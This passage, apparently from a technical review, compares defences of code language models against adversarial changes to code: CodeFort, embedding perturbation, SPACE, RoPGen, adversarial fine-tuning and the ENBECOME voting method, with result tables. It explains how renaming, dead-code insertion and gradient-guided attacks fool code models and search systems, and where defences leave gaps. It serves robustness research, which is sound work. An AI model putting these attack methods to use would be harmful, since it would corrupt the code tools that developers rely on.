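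|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 4.32 | 7.52 | 10.64 | 12.51 |
| CodeGen-2B | 11.72 | 16.66 | 22.90 | 23.15 |
| CodeGen-6B | 13.71 | 20.19 | 28.06 | 29.56 |

Plain data augmentation achieved 63% of CodeFort's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest model, 96% on the middle one and 84% on the largest. CodeFort was significantly better than data augmentation in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and change, and significantly worse in one. On unaltered problems, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 45.54 with CodeFort and 47.27 with ordinary fine-tuning.

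Zhang and colleagues measured each component's effect only on the smallest model. For the middle rows of the next table, they applied the components to changes that leave the correct code the same and used plain data augmentation for the other changes.

| Training of CodeGen-350M | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.67 | 7.52 |
| Data augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 |
| With masked loss | 23.77 | 11.10 |
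| With masked loss and batch augmentation | 24.90 | 11.01 |
| With logit pairing as well | 24.67 | 11.48 |
| Complete CodeFort | 24.69 | 12.51 |

Batch augmentation seems to have no effect here, but it also lowers the share of altered examples from 25% to 20%. With masked loss and a 20% share but no batch augmentation, the model scored only 10.48. Each technique adds around half a point, while training on altered examples at all adds about three.

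The average also hides a large difference between the kinds of change. For the largest model, four of them gave these scores:

| Change | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data augmentation | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert dead code | 3.32 | 38.86 | 41.16 |
| Insert blank lines | 39.74 | 46.19 | 48.58 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 22.11 | 22.78 | 25.06 |
| Rename a variable (most harmful of three methods) | 37.07 | 37.07 | 36.03 |

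Training made the models much more robust to dead code but no more robust to renaming. The training and test programs contain the same kinds of inserted block, so the models may have learned to recognise them. Training with names chosen by gradient might work better against renaming than training with random names did, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try it. They also didn't test the models against an attack that searches for harmful changes.

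### Perturbing embeddings during training

A developer can use the gradient without choosing any names, by altering the vectors that represent them. A typical version of this training has four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings.
2. Add a small vector $\delta$ to the embedding of a name, in the direction that raises the loss. To imitate renaming, use the same $\delta$ wherever the name appears.
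3. If $\delta$ is longer than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, shorten it to that length.
4. Run the model forwards and backwards on the altered embeddings, and update the weights.

The first three steps can run several times. With $K$ rounds, training takes $3K + 3$ forward equivalents per program, so one round doubles the computation and three rounds quadruple it. The method doesn't need to parse the program, score a vocabulary or check that a new name is legal.

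The method's weakness is that the altered embedding usually doesn't belong to any name, so no one could write a program that produces it. In the two-number example used earlier for gradient attacks, "buffer" had the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and its gradients added up to (0.5, −1.0). With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the method moves the embedding to about (1.13, −0.07), which should raise the loss by 0.34. The nearest of the three alternative names, "buf", is 0.51 away from "buffer", which is outside the limit. The most harmful, "queue", is 1.25 away and should raise the loss by 0.80. A model could therefore resist every change within the limit and still fail when someone renames the variable. A larger limit would include real names, but also many more points that don't match any name.

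SPACE (2022) trains code models on worst-case embeddings. In 2026, Han and colleagues compared it with RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles. They applied each method to CodeBERT and attacked the resulting models with MHM, ALERT and CODA. The success rates below are averages over the three attacks.

| Defence | Success rate, vulnerability detection | Training time | Success rate, clone detection | Training time |
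|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | – | 21.5% | – |
| SPACE | 27.3% | 37 minutes | 12.5% | 2.9 hours |
| RoPGen | 21.8% | 39 hours | 5.5% | 95 hours |

(Han and colleagues give RoPGen's average on clone detection as 3.52%, but the three rates they list average 5.5%.) On vulnerability detection, SPACE achieved almost three quarters of RoPGen's reduction in less than 2% of the time. Both methods slightly raised accuracy on unaltered programs. In relative terms, this kind of training should take about as much computing on a model with billions of weights, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would protect a model of that size.

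### Adversarial fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

*Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, attacks a model with 1.5 billion weights directly but tests adversarial fine-tuning only on CodeT5+, which has 110 million. The researchers fine-tuned one version of CodeT5+ only for robustness and another on a mix of robustness and ordinary search training. The last two columns show how much the similarity score rises under attack.

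| Fine-tuning | Correct program in top five | Rise from stored examples | Rise from a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 39.9 | – |
| Robustness only | 42.6% | −22.7 | 7.1 |
| Mixed | 89.4% | 4.0 | 34.7 |

The mixed version looked robust against adversarial examples made for the original model, but a new attack on its own weights was almost as effective as before. The other version resisted new attacks much better but became nearly useless for search. A larger model might have more capacity to learn both search and robustness, though this experiment can't show that.

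Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that they train while keeping the original weights fixed. This saves memory and up to a third of the computation in a training step, but it doesn't reduce the computation a search attack needs. With the full saving, CodeAttack's minimum of 4,096 passes would take about 2,000 times as much computation as the training step, instead of 1,400 times. One gradient for an attack would take about as much computation as the training step.

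### Robustness boundaries

ENBECOME, a method Han and colleagues published in March 2026, involves no training. For each prediction, it makes 100 copies of the program. In each copy, it chooses 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes some of their characters. It then runs the model on every copy and returns the most common answer.

The vote also gives a robustness boundary, which is the number of identifiers an attacker could rename without changing the answer. Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers, each copy leaves $k$ of them intact, and the attacker renames $r$. If a copy scrambles all the renamed identifiers, the attack has no effect on it. The chance that at least one renamed identifier survives is

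$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

and the answer is safe if

$$p_{\text{low}} - \beta\, p_{\text{high}} > 0.5$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are lower and upper estimates, based on the 100 votes, of how often the model answers correctly on such copies. The method sets these estimates for 99.9% confidence.

The example function has eight identifiers ($h = 8$), and scrambling about 90% of the names leaves one intact, so $\beta = r/8$. If all 100 copies give the correct answer, $p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.933 and $p_{\text{high}}$ is almost 1. With three renamed identifiers, the left side is 0.933 − 0.375 = 0.558, which is enough. With four, it is 0.433, which is too low, so the limit is three even when all the copies agree.

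CodeBERT's boundary averaged 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers per test program on vulnerability detection and 2.39 of 8.20 on clone detection. This boundary covers only renaming, so an attacker could still add dead code or rewrite a loop.

A more serious gap is that the proof assumes scrambling removes every trace of the original name, so that a copy looks the same whether or not the attacker renamed the variable. But ENBECOME only edits the characters, so "buffer" might become "bufQer" and "queue" might become "quQeue", which are still different names and may affect the model differently. The guarantee would hold for a version that replaced each chosen name with a fixed placeholder, though its accuracy might be lower. For the published method, the boundary is better read as an estimate. The proof also multiplies $\beta$ by $p_{\text{high}}$ as if the two events were independent. Leaving out $p_{\text{high}}$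 would be safe and makes almost no difference when the vote is nearly unanimous.

In practice, the vote works well against existing attacks. On vulnerability detection, it cut the average success rate of attacks on CodeBERT from 42.4% to 9.7%, and on clone detection from 21.5% to 1.3%. Accuracy on unaltered programs hardly changed. If the researchers made the adversarial examples against the undefended model, however, an attacker who searched against the vote itself would probably succeed more often, though each query would take 100 model runs.

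The same multiplier applies to every ordinary user. On vulnerability detection, running the model took 0.724 seconds per program with ENBECOME and 0.010 to 0.015 seconds with the two trained defences. Making the copies took another 1.3 seconds per program. Han and colleagues count this as preparation, although every new program needs its own copies. At a total of about 2 seconds per program, ENBECOME would take 24 days to check a million functions on the same machine, while a trained model would take three or four hours. ENBECOME avoids RoPGen's 39 hours of training, but its slower predictions cancel out that saving after about 69,000 programs, or after about 1,100 when the comparison is with SPACE's training time.

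The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works on large models. It reduced the ALERT attack's success rate from 86.5% to 30.0% on StarCoder and from 68.7% to 28.7% on CodeLlama. But before the attack, these models' accuracy was only 50.1% and 48.2% on a task with two possible answers, which is about the same as guessing. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as class labels do, and a code generator's outputs will often differ even when they are all correct.

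### Are larger models more robust without this training?

After a change to the code's syntax, three original CodeGen models lost almost all of their scores: 95.9% for the smallest, 96.4% for the middle one and 95.8% for the largest. Averaged over all four groups of changes, the loss was 80% for the smallest model and 69% for each of the other two. Three larger or newer models, StarCoder, WizardCoder and CodeGen-16B, lost 84% to 93% of their scores after syntax changes, in an easier test that used five altered versions of each problem instead of ten.

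Size didn't protect the code-search models in *Vulnerable Code Search* either. The researchers replaced 10% of the irrelevant programs in each search with adversarial ones generated using CodeT5+. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct program always comes first, fell from 74.1 to 1.8 on CodeT5+ itself and from 83.0 to 6.0 on Nomic-embed-code, which has about 60 times as many weights.

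General-purpose language models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro were between 92% and 99% accurate at picking the function that matched a description, and putting two adversarial functions among the candidates lowered their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. This was a different task with fewer adversarial programs, so the smaller drop may not come from the models' size. The attack also used CodeT5+'s gradients, and an attack that targeted these models directly might lower their accuracy more.

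*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) compared seven models with 125 million to 7 billion weights on authorship attribution. The four smallest lost less accuracy under attack than the larger ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger models' reliance on a few kinds of token, such as identifiers or keywords, which made them fail when an attack changed those tokens, while the smaller models drew on many kinds. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the largest model, Code Llama, because the researchers could fine-tune it only partly, with low-rank adapters.

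Two of the small models had also gone through contrastive training on altered programs before fine-tuning. Dipongkor and colleagues found that these models resisted renaming, reordering and dead code much better than otherwise similar models without it. Zhang and colleagues tried a comparable objective on CodeGen-350M, but the model's score on altered problems rose only from 7.52 to 7.79. They suggest that comparing whole programs is too coarse for a model that predicts one token at a time.
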